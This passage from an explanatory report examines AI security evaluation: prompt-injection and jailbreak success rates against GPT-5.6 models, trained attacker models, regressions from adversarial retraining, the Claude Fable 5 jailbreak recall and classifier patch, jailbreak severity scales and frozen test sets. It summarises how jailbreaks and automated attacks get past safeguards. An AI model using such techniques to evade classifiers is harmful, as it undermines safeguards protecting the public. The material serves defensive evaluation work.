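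TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports separate indirect results that OpenAI later published for the three models. In these results, the models rank in the opposite order from the outside tests.

| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, per attempt | Benchmark quoted by Schneier, within 15 attempts | Yin and colleagues, within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
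| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% | Not tested |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% | 45.0% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% | 93.8% |

The rates in different columns aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI's three figures are so close that their order may mean little. But Luna looks at least as safe as the other two models in OpenAI's tests and much less safe in both of the other columns. Even on single attempts, Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded 69.6% of the time against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if all three models had learned to resist GPT-Red but the smaller ones had learned less that carried over to other attacks.

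Other explanations are possible. Yin and colleagues used different tasks from OpenAI and ran the models at medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI used roughly the equivalent of high. Their main benchmark also included the coding tasks on which they had trained the attacker. Attackers trained in the same way did worse on AgentDojo, which played no part in the training, but they still succeeded within ten attempts in 72.5% of cases against Luna and 29.9% against Terra. The static attacks that came with AgentDojo never worked on either model. Overall, the evidence points to partial overfitting. OpenAI's hardening stopped old attacks and weak attackers, and Yin and colleagues got past it only after finding a better training method.

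Their attacker also worked on models it had never trained against. It succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, the successor to GPT-5.6 Luna, while the benchmark's static attack succeeded in none against the same model. Against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 it reached 35.5%, and further training on that model raised this to 82.3%. The increase suggests that OpenAI's tests may have missed successful attacks, because they used a GPT-Red that had never trained against GPT-5.6. Meta then released Muse Spark 1.3 and reported better resistance to prompt injection, but the attacker trained on version 1.2 still succeeded against it in 73.9% of cases without further training.

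### People as independent attackers

Public competitions can test a system against attackers who had no part in its training in a way that a single research team can't, because hundreds of strangers bring their own ideas. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, values them because participants develop new attacks. The security firm Gray Swan ran one such competition, the one behind OpenAI's archive, with help from British and American government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reported the results in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. In more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, 464 participants tried to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and they succeeded against every model.

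Those results appeared in March 2026, four months before GPT-5.6, so the participants never attacked it. A new round with GPT-5.6 among the targets would have tested OpenAI's claim much better than replaying the old attacks did.

OpenAI first spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one it found succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same jailbreak succeeded on none, but that result is evidence about only one attack. The UK's AI Security Institute then found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers had more information than real attackers would, including the exact wording of the policies and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected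 further testing to find similar ones.

Independent tests are hard to reuse. *AutoPI* notes that developers use successful attacks both to train the next model and to test the next defence. Once a developer has trained on an outside team's attacks, a good score on them is again evidence only about familiar attacks, so testing the next version requires attackers with new methods. The outside team can learn more from each test if it finishes before handing over any attacks and also replays the developer's old ones. The difference between the success rates of the old attacks and the team's own then gives a rough measure of how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

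An evaluation also has to test the version people use. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a different model into ChatGPT under the same name, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the July version remained in Codex and another product. For the August model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports only one prompt injection test, which used known attacks that arrive through connected apps. The model resisted all of them, as had GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model. The document does not report a repeat of the harder tests with GPT-Red.

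## When fixing new attacks brings back old ones

Suppose the bookshop's developer retrains its chatbot until crossword clues no longer reveal a novel's ending. A customer then tries last year's librarian request, which the previous version had refused, and gets the ending. This is a regression, meaning that an attack an older version resisted succeeds against a newer one. Regressions are awkward because the developer believes it has fixed the weakness and may have let someone publish the details.

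A model can become vulnerable to old attacks again in three main ways. Training on new attacks can overwrite its resistance to old ones. An attacker and a defender that adapt to each other can cycle through the same strategies. Updates made for other reasons can also weaken the safeguards.

### Regressions within a falling total

Suppose a developer replays 1,000 archived attacks on two versions. Version 1 fails to stop 100 of them and version 2 fails to stop 60.

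| | Version 2 blocks the attack | Version 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 blocked the attack | 880 | 20 |
| Version 1 failed | 60 | 40 |

The drop in the attack success rate from 10% to 6% is a real improvement, but version 1 would have stopped a third of the attacks that work against version 2. A reader who saw only the totals, 100 and 60, could tell only that there were between 0 and 60 regressions.

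Researchers call the 20 cases negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, here 2%. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to attacks on image classifiers. They computed new attacks against each model instead of replaying old ones. They counted an image as a negative flip if their software, which could alter the image only within a fixed limit, failed to fool the old model but fooled the new one.

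In a comparison of seven published classifiers, roughly 2% to 6% of images were safe with the old model but vulnerable with the new one, even when the new model was more robust overall. In one such upgrade, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net gain of 18 images out of 2,000. The new model fixed 144 vulnerable images but made 126 others vulnerable. The models were trained separately and had different designs, so these results show what replacing a model can do, not what one more round of hardening does.

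*RADE* measures drift as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different kinds of outcome for the same request, so it counts changes in both directions. In the example, drift is 8% because 60 attacks stopped working and 20 started working. An update that stopped 80 attacks and enabled none would have the same drift. Counting negative flips separates harm from improvement, but someone must first judge which outcome was right.

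Chance affects both measures. If an attack works half the time against a model that never changes, two runs will show a negative flip a quarter of the time. The developer should therefore run the old version twice to count the flips that occur without an update. Both measures can also miss a lasting regression if the developer compares only neighbouring versions. If version 1 blocks an attack and versions 2 and 3 don't, comparing versions 2 and 3 shows no change.

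### How training overwrites earlier resistance

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the examples it is trained on. If those examples do not include the old attacks, nothing prevents training from changing the weights that helped the model resist them. Researchers call the resulting loss of resistance catastrophic forgetting.

Dai and colleagues (2025) studied continual adaptive robustness using a sequence of four attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten categories. The first attack limits the total change to an image, the second warps the image, the third limits the change to any one pixel, and the fourth shifts the colours. They trained a classifier against the first attack, then fine-tuned it as each new one arrived. The table gives the percentage of images that the model classified correctly under each attack when each update used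 only the newest attack. The last column counts an image only if the model classified it correctly under all four attacks.

| Latest training | Total change | Warping | Per-pixel change | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| Warping | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| Per-pixel change | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| Recolouring | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |

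Each row is a version and each column an attack, so reading down a column shows what happened to one fix. Training on warping raised accuracy under that attack from 2.1% to 54.5%, but two updates later it had fallen back to 3.9%. A developer who tested each version only on the attack it had just trained on would have seen only the diagonal (69.7%, 54.5%, 41.6% and 69.0%) and missed the drop. The cells to the right of the diagonal show each version's accuracy under attacks that the defender had not yet discovered.

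A model can evidently become weak against an attack and later recover without anyone working on that weakness. Accuracy under the first attack dropped by 24 points after training on warping and recovered after training on per-pixel changes, presumably because per-pixel changes are similar to the first attack.

The order of the attacks matters too. In *Defense without Forgetting*, Zhou and Hua (2024) trained a classifier on a strong attack that alters an image in many small steps, then on a weaker one that does it in a single step. Its accuracy under the strong attack ended at 17.1%, compared with 42.6% for a model trained on both together. But it scored higher under the weak attack, at 60.2% against 49.8%, so testing on the newest attack alone would have made the model that had forgotten more look better. They also found forgetting when the second attack was just a weaker setting of the first,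 which suggests that patching a mild variant of an attack may weaken an earlier fix for the severe one.

### Replaying old attacks and steadying the outputs

The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing old attacks into the training for each update. Dai and colleagues tried two forms. The first, which takes less computation, applies one known attack to each small batch of images and most often picks the attacks that currently cause the most errors. The second applies every known attack to every image and trains the model on whichever does the most damage.

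They also added a regularization term, a penalty that discourages some behaviour during training. Here it discourages large changes in the model's scores. A classifier gives every category a score h(x) and picks the highest. The penalty is:

R = average over images x of [ the largest distance between h(x′) and h(x) for any permitted alteration x′ ]

Training then minimises the usual loss plus λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

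Suppose an image of a cat scores 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". If no permitted alteration can move either score by more than 1, "cat" stays at 5 or above and "dog" at 3 or below, so the answer can't change, whichever attack made the alteration. Dai and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the scores, plus an allowance for having only a sample of images. If both attacks can barely move the scores, a model that does well against the new attack can't do much worse against the old one.

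However, the proof requires both movements to be small, and an update that uses only the newest attack penalises only the movement caused by that attack, so the old attack's effect may still grow. The theorem is a reason to expect less forgetting, but experiments are needed to measure how much less.

| Method for each update | Accuracy under warping | Accuracy under all four attacks | Hours for the last update |
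|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 3.9% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| Newest attack only, with the penalty | 25.8% | 19.2% | 4.2 |
| Cheaper replay | 44.8% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| Cheaper replay, with the penalty | 58.5% | 34.9% | 3.4 |
| Every known attack on every image | 57.5% | 36.0% | 8.5 |

Most of the improvement came from replay. Adding the penalty to a less compute-intensive form of replay raised the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks by 5.48 percentage points, from 29.44% to 34.92%. (The paper's introduction lists only three attacks for this gain, but the results are for four.) Part of the gain came from initial training, when the penalised models had also used the penalty. The most thorough replay did slightly better but took two and a half times as much computation. Even the best of these models failed on nearly two-thirds of the images under at least one attack.

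Developers could instead retrain from scratch on all the attacks known so far. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model trained this way reached 37.4% accuracy under all four attacks, but training took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole sequence of training rounds using faster replay with the penalty. On two other image sets, training from scratch outperformed fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is best in general.

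### Can attacker and defender go round in circles?

Forgetting can also trap an attacker and a defender in a cycle. Suppose a defender can learn to resist librarian requests or crossword clues, but tends to forget how to resist one when it learns to resist the other. When librarian requests fail, an attacker that learns from success switches to clues. The defender then trains on clues, and librarian requests start working again. This can repeat indefinitely, with each side improving against its current opponent while the product gets no safer.

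The training set-up allows old attacks to return. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) updates an attacking and a defending language model in turn, and the defender's reward rises as the attacker's falls. The paper compares this to generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fake images and another tries to spot them. These networks are known to cycle sometimes instead of settling down.

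Language models have shown parts of the pattern. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) had an attacker search for jailbreaks, retrained the defender on those that worked, and then had the attacker search again. Fictional scenarios and role-play were the largest group of successful strategies in the first round, at about 25%. In the second round they fell below 5%, and neutral technical language and indirect questions became the main successful strategies. To see the old strategies return, the researchers would have needed more than two rounds and a defender that was free to forget. TheyLimited forgetting by restarting each time from the original model and training it on the stored successful attacks.

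The attacker can also stop using some strategies, so the defender no longer gets practice against them. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender together in three runs and measured how much the attacker's attempts at each harmful request differed from one another. After 24 updates to the attacker, this variety had fallen to about 62% of its original level, even though the attacks were succeeding more often. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, so a developer who checked only then would have missed the later decline.

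*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that by the end of such training, 83% to 88% of the attacks shared an opening. The attacks narrowed about as much against a defender that never changed, so training the two sides against each other probably didn't cause the narrowing. The defender that did train learned its examples almost perfectly, but 57% to 65% of the attacks in the last rounds still worked, so its score on those examples didn't show that it had closed the weakness. Each of its updates was very short, and longer training might have done better. OpenAI used many defenders in self-play with GPT-Red, which should make both narrowing and cycling less likely but doesn't rule them out.

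### Updates that loosen safeguards by accident

A model may also lose its existing resistance to attacks when its developer is trying to improve something else. Angioni and colleagues tested a training method that was meant to stop image classifiers from making new mistakes on ordinary images, but was not designed to preserve robustness. In one upgrade, it cut the error rate on ordinary images from 12.9% to 5.4%, but the error rate under attack rose from 40.7% to 84.1%.

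Language models can lose refusals in a similar way, as Kaplan's experiment with correct medical advice suggested. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which fine-tuning on a handful of harmless-looking examples made a model stop refusing. When *MetaDefense* (2025) extended the fine-tuning of a small model from 20 passes through the data to 100, attack success against five existing defences rose by 5 to 20 percentage points. In both cases the fine-tuning simulated an attacker trying to weaken the model, so the results are weak evidence of how often a developer's routine updates do the same damage.

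Evidence from commercial releases is closer to ordinary practice but harder to interpret. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 harmful prompts to four models that accept text and images, and later to their successors. Professional red-teamers wrote the prompts, half of them text only and half with an image. People rated the answers for harm.

| Older and newer model | Older success rate | Newer success rate | Change in percentage points |
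|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% | +10 |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% | −7 |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% | −5 |

Ford and colleagues write these changes as "+8%" and "+10%", but they are percentage points. In relative terms, attack success rose by about 40% for the GPT models and more than doubled for the Claude models. The rates for the older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, are somewhat uncertain because they are much lower in the paper's main text than in its appendix. The table uses the appendix rates, which are the only ones that match the reported changes.

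The GPT result also combines opposite trends: attack success fell from 30% to 26% with text-only prompts but tripled from 9% to 27% with images. Even when a model's total improves, it can get worse on individual prompts. Given its totals, Pixtral could have no new failures or new failures on up to 38% of the prompts.

None of this shows that hardening made the GPT and Claude models worse. Each successor differed from its predecessor in many ways, and the researchers could see only the answers. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often, which may have been a deliberate attempt to make them more useful. The number of raters also fell from 17 to 12, and a stricter group would find more harm in the same answers. To isolate the effect of hardening, someone would have to train two copies of one model, identical except that only one was hardened, and run the old attacks on both. Developers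 can do this, but outsiders generally can't unless the weights are public.

### How much carries over to language models

Language models store old and new behaviour in the same weights, so they can forget for the same reason as image classifiers. How much they forget may be quite different, because they are far larger and developers usually mix new attacks with a lot of other training data. The penalty on changing scores is also harder to apply to language models. A small alteration to a picture of a cat never turns it into a picture of a dog, but a few extra words in a prompt can change what a good answer would be. A model trained to give the same answer whatever the wording would therefore fail to change its answer in some cases where it should.

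The most encouraging evidence comes from classifier safeguards. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) updated a small filter on successive waves of jailbreaks, adjusting only a small part of its weights. The filter's F1 score on the kind of prompts it was originally trained on stayed at about 85, varying by only 0.4 points. But the paper measured forgetting on those original prompts, not on the earlier waves of jailbreaks, so the filter could have lost its resistance to the first wave without affecting this score.

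*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor updates in live use. When staff confirm a new kind of attack or harmful request, software generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and retrains the current filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The team, which includes Sangfor employees, reports that the filter kept its general screening ability through six updates. This is encouraging for fast hardening, but general ability is an average over many kinds of request, so it can stay level while one earlier fix fails.

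Some direct evidence points the other way. Dinan and colleagues' filter lost five points on its original test after three rounds of attacks. It seems likely that hardening sometimes revives old attacks on language models, but these studies don't show how often.

### Finding regressions and dealing with them

A developer can check whether its own fixes bring back old attacks by keeping a table like the one for the image attacks. Each row is a version of the system, and each column is a dated attack set, such as all the attacks confirmed in March. The developer should compare each new result with the best earlier one in its column, not just the one in the previous row. It also needs to use the same judge throughout and keep old versions in working order so that it can test them on new attack sets.

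Because these attacks are static, the table will miss some regressions. For the most serious attacks, it is worth having an attacker adapt each one to the new version, much as Angioni and colleagues computed fresh attacks for each classifier.

Replay in training uses the same archive, so the developer has to hold out part of every set for the table. Zhou and Hua also point out that privacy rules may prevent developers from keeping old data, and that training on every attack takes more computation as more are discovered. Their alternative needs no stored attacks. It trains the new model to match the previous model's outputs on altered versions of the new data. In the test with the strong and weak attacks, this kept accuracy under the strong attack at 43.0%, about the same as joint training.

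Another option is to defend the model without changing its weights. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) proposes turning each observed jailbreak into a written rule, which the model consults when it answers. Training can't overwrite these rules, and a developer can delete a bad one in seconds. But the list keeps growing, and a new rule may still change how the model applies an old one. *RADE* recommends a similar approach for new information in general, storing it in an external memory first and retraining only on what proves stable.

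A release gate is a rule that stops a new version from shipping if it fails certain tests. In Sangfor's process, a retrained filter that falls short of its target goes back for more training data. To catch regressions, the gate must also cover old attacks, but requiring all of them to fail is too strict. Suppose 900 archived attacks each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding against a version that is no worse than the last. At least one will succeed in about 59% of test runs, so a zero-tolerance gate would block most harmless updates. A better gate repeats any attack that succeeds and sets stricter limits for attacks that could do serious damage. Running these tests still takes time, during which users remain exposed to the attack that prompted the update.

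If a regression gets through, the developer can roll back to the previous version. This is quick if the old version is still available, and easiest when only one part changed. Anthropic, for example, removed its word-limit instruction from Claude Code after four days. Rolling back a whole model is riskier. In the example with 1,000 attacks, returning to version 1 would block the 20 revived attacks but let 60 others work again. That makes sense only if the 20 are much more dangerous than the 60, or if a separate filter can stop the 60 while the developer trains version 3.

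## What a patch proves: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

When a developer says it has fixed an attack, readers can take this to mean several things. Suppose the bookshop's developer patches its chatbot against the librarian request. The developer might claim that this request no longer works (a technique claim), that no kind of role-play works any more (a class claim), or that customers can't get a novel's ending out of the chatbot at all (a system claim).

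The developer can test a technique claim by replaying the reported attack on the old and new versions. The attack should nearly always fail on the new version. It should still work on the old one, and if it doesn't, the test isn't reproducing it properly. The developer also needs to check that harmless requests resembling the attack still get through.

A claim about a class of attacks needs a definition of the class, written before the test, and adaptive attacks by people who didn't build the patch. An average block rate can mislead. If a class contains 200 techniques and the system stops all but one, it blocks 99.5% of the class, but anyone who knows the remaining technique succeeds every time.

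To support a system claim, a test must let attackers choose any route and must cover the whole product, including whatever responds when a filter blocks a request. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes such a claim, arguing that the company's safeguards against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons meet a standard in its own policy.

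### The recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

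On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak" and objected that recalling models for such findings would halt nearly all new releases. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and Amazon's narrow technique didn't contradict that result. If every model has narrow jailbreaks, as Anthropic believes, finding one in Fable 5 can't show that it is less safe than its rivals. But the statement also made a system claim, that the safeguards reduced Fable 5's risks to a level comparable with models already in use.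 The failure to find a universal jailbreak only partly supports that claim, because a narrow jailbreak can still do serious harm if it gives access to a dangerous capability.

The government let Mythos 5 return to a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier safeguard.

### What "over 99%" counts

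Anthropic says the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. The company's wording limits the claim to that technique.

It did not define a case. A case could be a repeat of Amazon's exact prompts, the same request in new words, or the same request about a different program. It also did not give the number of cases. If the classifier blocked 299 of 300 attempts, for example, the true block rate could be as low as about 98%.

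The figure is therefore weak evidence about variants. There is some reason for optimism, because Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report, and detecting a behaviour depends less on how the request is worded. But to support a claim about the whole class of attacks, Anthropic would have to publish results for new variants, preferably ones written by outsiders who could see which attempts failed.

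Anthropic says Fable 5 may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, though not enough detail to help an attacker. Someone who kept trying would probably get such an answer eventually, but Anthropic might well notice them first, because it monitors for attacks and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate any it finds. The 99% figure doesn't include this extra protection.

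The 99% figure also leaves out what happens after the classifier blocks a request. The system sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. The figure measures how often Fable 5 withholds an answer, but the user might still get the information from Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't report whether Opus 4.8 refuses the request as worded. The patch makes most sense as protection against people who use the technique on harder targets, where Fable 5 could find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

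The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the patch. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement is some evidence of that strength, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. But Anthropic's summary includes no success rate and doesn't compare the two sets of safeguards. If CAISI also considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, its judgment is little evidence that the patch made a difference.

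Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how many more. Even a small increase could affect far more ordinary users than attackers. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests use the technique, and the patch blocks 99 of them while wrongly flagging an extra 0.5% of the rest. It would then block about 5,000 more harmless requests, or about 50 for every attack it stops, though those users would still get an answer from a weaker model.

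### How serious was the bypass?

RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, gives the most alarming account. It says the jailbreak reportedly gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House worried about China getting access. Such a jailbreak is possible in principle, because anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect be using Mythos 5. But outsiders couldn't check whether this one got past them all, because the government published neither its order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time.

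Anthropic considers it a borderline case of routine defensive work. It reports that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the findings and reached a similar view. She wrote, "It's not a jailbreak," and described the prompts as something defenders need (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She is an outside expert, but Anthropic showed her the document. Amazon declined to discuss the details of its conversations with the government.

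Two things complicate Anthropic's account. First, the list it published in July of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block includes exploit development. Security professionals write exploits every day to confirm that flaws are real, but by that list the demonstration looks more serious than the requests Anthropic blocks only out of caution. Second, the tests with other models show only that these particular results were not special. Finding out how far the technique could go would require trying it on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but it describes no such test.

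Others suspected a political dispute. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) attributes that label to the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. It also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. However, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request. That suggests the government was moving, rather erratically, towards controlling powerful models in general, and not only quarrelling with one company.

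The public evidence suggests that the bypass was minor, but most of it comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose if people concluded otherwise. Politics may still have influenced the government's response. The order was an odd remedy for a faulty safeguard, since it would have left American criminals free to use the technique. It makes more sense as an attempt to keep a powerful model away from foreigners.

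### Severity scales

Part of the trouble was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The scale has four parts:

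| Part | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other widely available tools can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one narrow target | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

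Under the fuller draft Anthropic published in July, assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example if no quick fix exists or if several jailbreaks are worse in combination, but not lower it.

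If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0, whatever the other three scores would have been. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique probably belongs at CJS-0. The government might have chosen a different baseline or doubted that the demonstration showed everything the technique could do. Using the scale wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but it would have made clear what the two sides disagreed about.

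Like a safety claim, a severity score needs a date and a version, because it can change even when the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores zero. A score can also rise. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero for discoverability, then the full discoverability score once it is public.

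The scale also depends on researchers reporting what they find. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 at the same time, but in August *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argued that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three parts of Anthropic's draft. Like that draft, it rates jailbreaks one at a time. Low ratings for every known jailbreak wouldn't show that an AI system is safe, because they don't cover jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

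### An outside test in July

Four weeks after Fable 5 returned, the nonprofit FAR.AI published broader evidence in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, used software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks. They then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak using FAR.AI's tools.

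Finding a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. This supports a class claim much better than the 99% figure does, because the attacks were unrelated to Amazon's report and FAR.AI didn't build the safeguards. It isn't enough to support a system claim, because a state or a criminal gang can easily afford $14,000, and FAR.AI says skilled attackers could probably find many more ways past the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 using inside information.

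"Universal" has also meant different things in different tests. When Anthropic tested an early classifier system in 2025, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got answers to all ten forbidden questions. FAR.AI's rule would have counted one that got eight, so "no universal jailbreak" was an easier claim to make under Anthropic's 2025 rule.

### Blocking less in August

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones about symptoms and lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) announced a looser classifier. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model.

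The 85% reduction measures how much less often the new classifier diverts requests, but it doesn't show whether the classifier still catches the dangerous ones. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. The new one would divert about 150, and the reduction would be 85% whether those 150 included all ten dangerous requests or none. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but it didn't publish a miss rate. It also didn't report any new attempts to jailbreak the classifier, although its own assessments had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities that are unavailable elsewhere.

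The August update also weakens an argument Anthropic made in June about cybersecurity. Anthropic had set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would usually unlock only requests within this safety margin. The update shrank the corresponding margin in biology. This matters little if the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, but otherwise a jailbreak of the same strength could now unlock something more dangerous.

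| Earlier claim | After the June patch | After the August update |
|---|---|---|
| No tester has found a universal jailbreak (12 June) | Still likely for cybersecurity, if the new classifier blocks everything the old one did | Needs new tests in biology |
| Fable 5's risks are comparable to those of existing models (12 June) | CAISI's verdict helps, but includes no figures | Depends on an unpublished miss rate in biology |
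| The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases (30 June) | Describes this version | Stands if the cybersecurity classifier hasn't changed |
| A universal jailbreak would cost over $14,000 to find (29 July) | Came later | Needs new tests in biology |

The June patch sent blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. By August, Opus 5 was handling blocked biology requests. If blocked cybersecurity requests now go to Opus 5 as well, Fable 5 may still block Amazon's technique just as often, but a more capable model would answer the people who try it. Anthropic could check this by rerunning the technique on the whole system and reporting what the user receives.

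## Frozen evaluation sets: what they can and cannot show

A frozen evaluation set is a collection of test cases and scoring rules that testers keep unchanged so they can compare versions. Rerunning Amazon's technique on each new version of Fable 5 would be a very small frozen evaluation. There are three main kinds of frozen set, and a set that suits one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

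| Kind of set | Who can see it | Training on it | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression archive | The developer | Allowed for part of it | Do attacks that we fixed earlier still fail? |
| Sealed set | A few testers | Never | Does the new version resist attacks of this kind that it hasn't trained on? |
| Public benchmark | Everyone | Nobody can rule it out | How do different developers' systems compare under the same rules? |

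A regression archive can still reveal problems after the developer has trained on some of it. Something has gone wrong if the bookshop's chatbot falls for a librarian request from its training data, but resisting that request is very little evidence of how it would handle others.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, has over 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) disguised 264 harmful requests from the public set using twelve known jailbreak techniques. They published the broad categories of attack but kept the specific techniques and the disguised prompts private so that developers couldn't train on them.

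### Freezing the judge and the settings

Freezing the list of attacks isn't enough to make scores comparable, because a score also depends on who judges the answers and how the model runs. Maple and colleagues measure a "resilience gap", which is how many percentage points more often a model gives unsafe answers under attack than when it gets the same requests without an attack. The average gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. They warn against reading this drop as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

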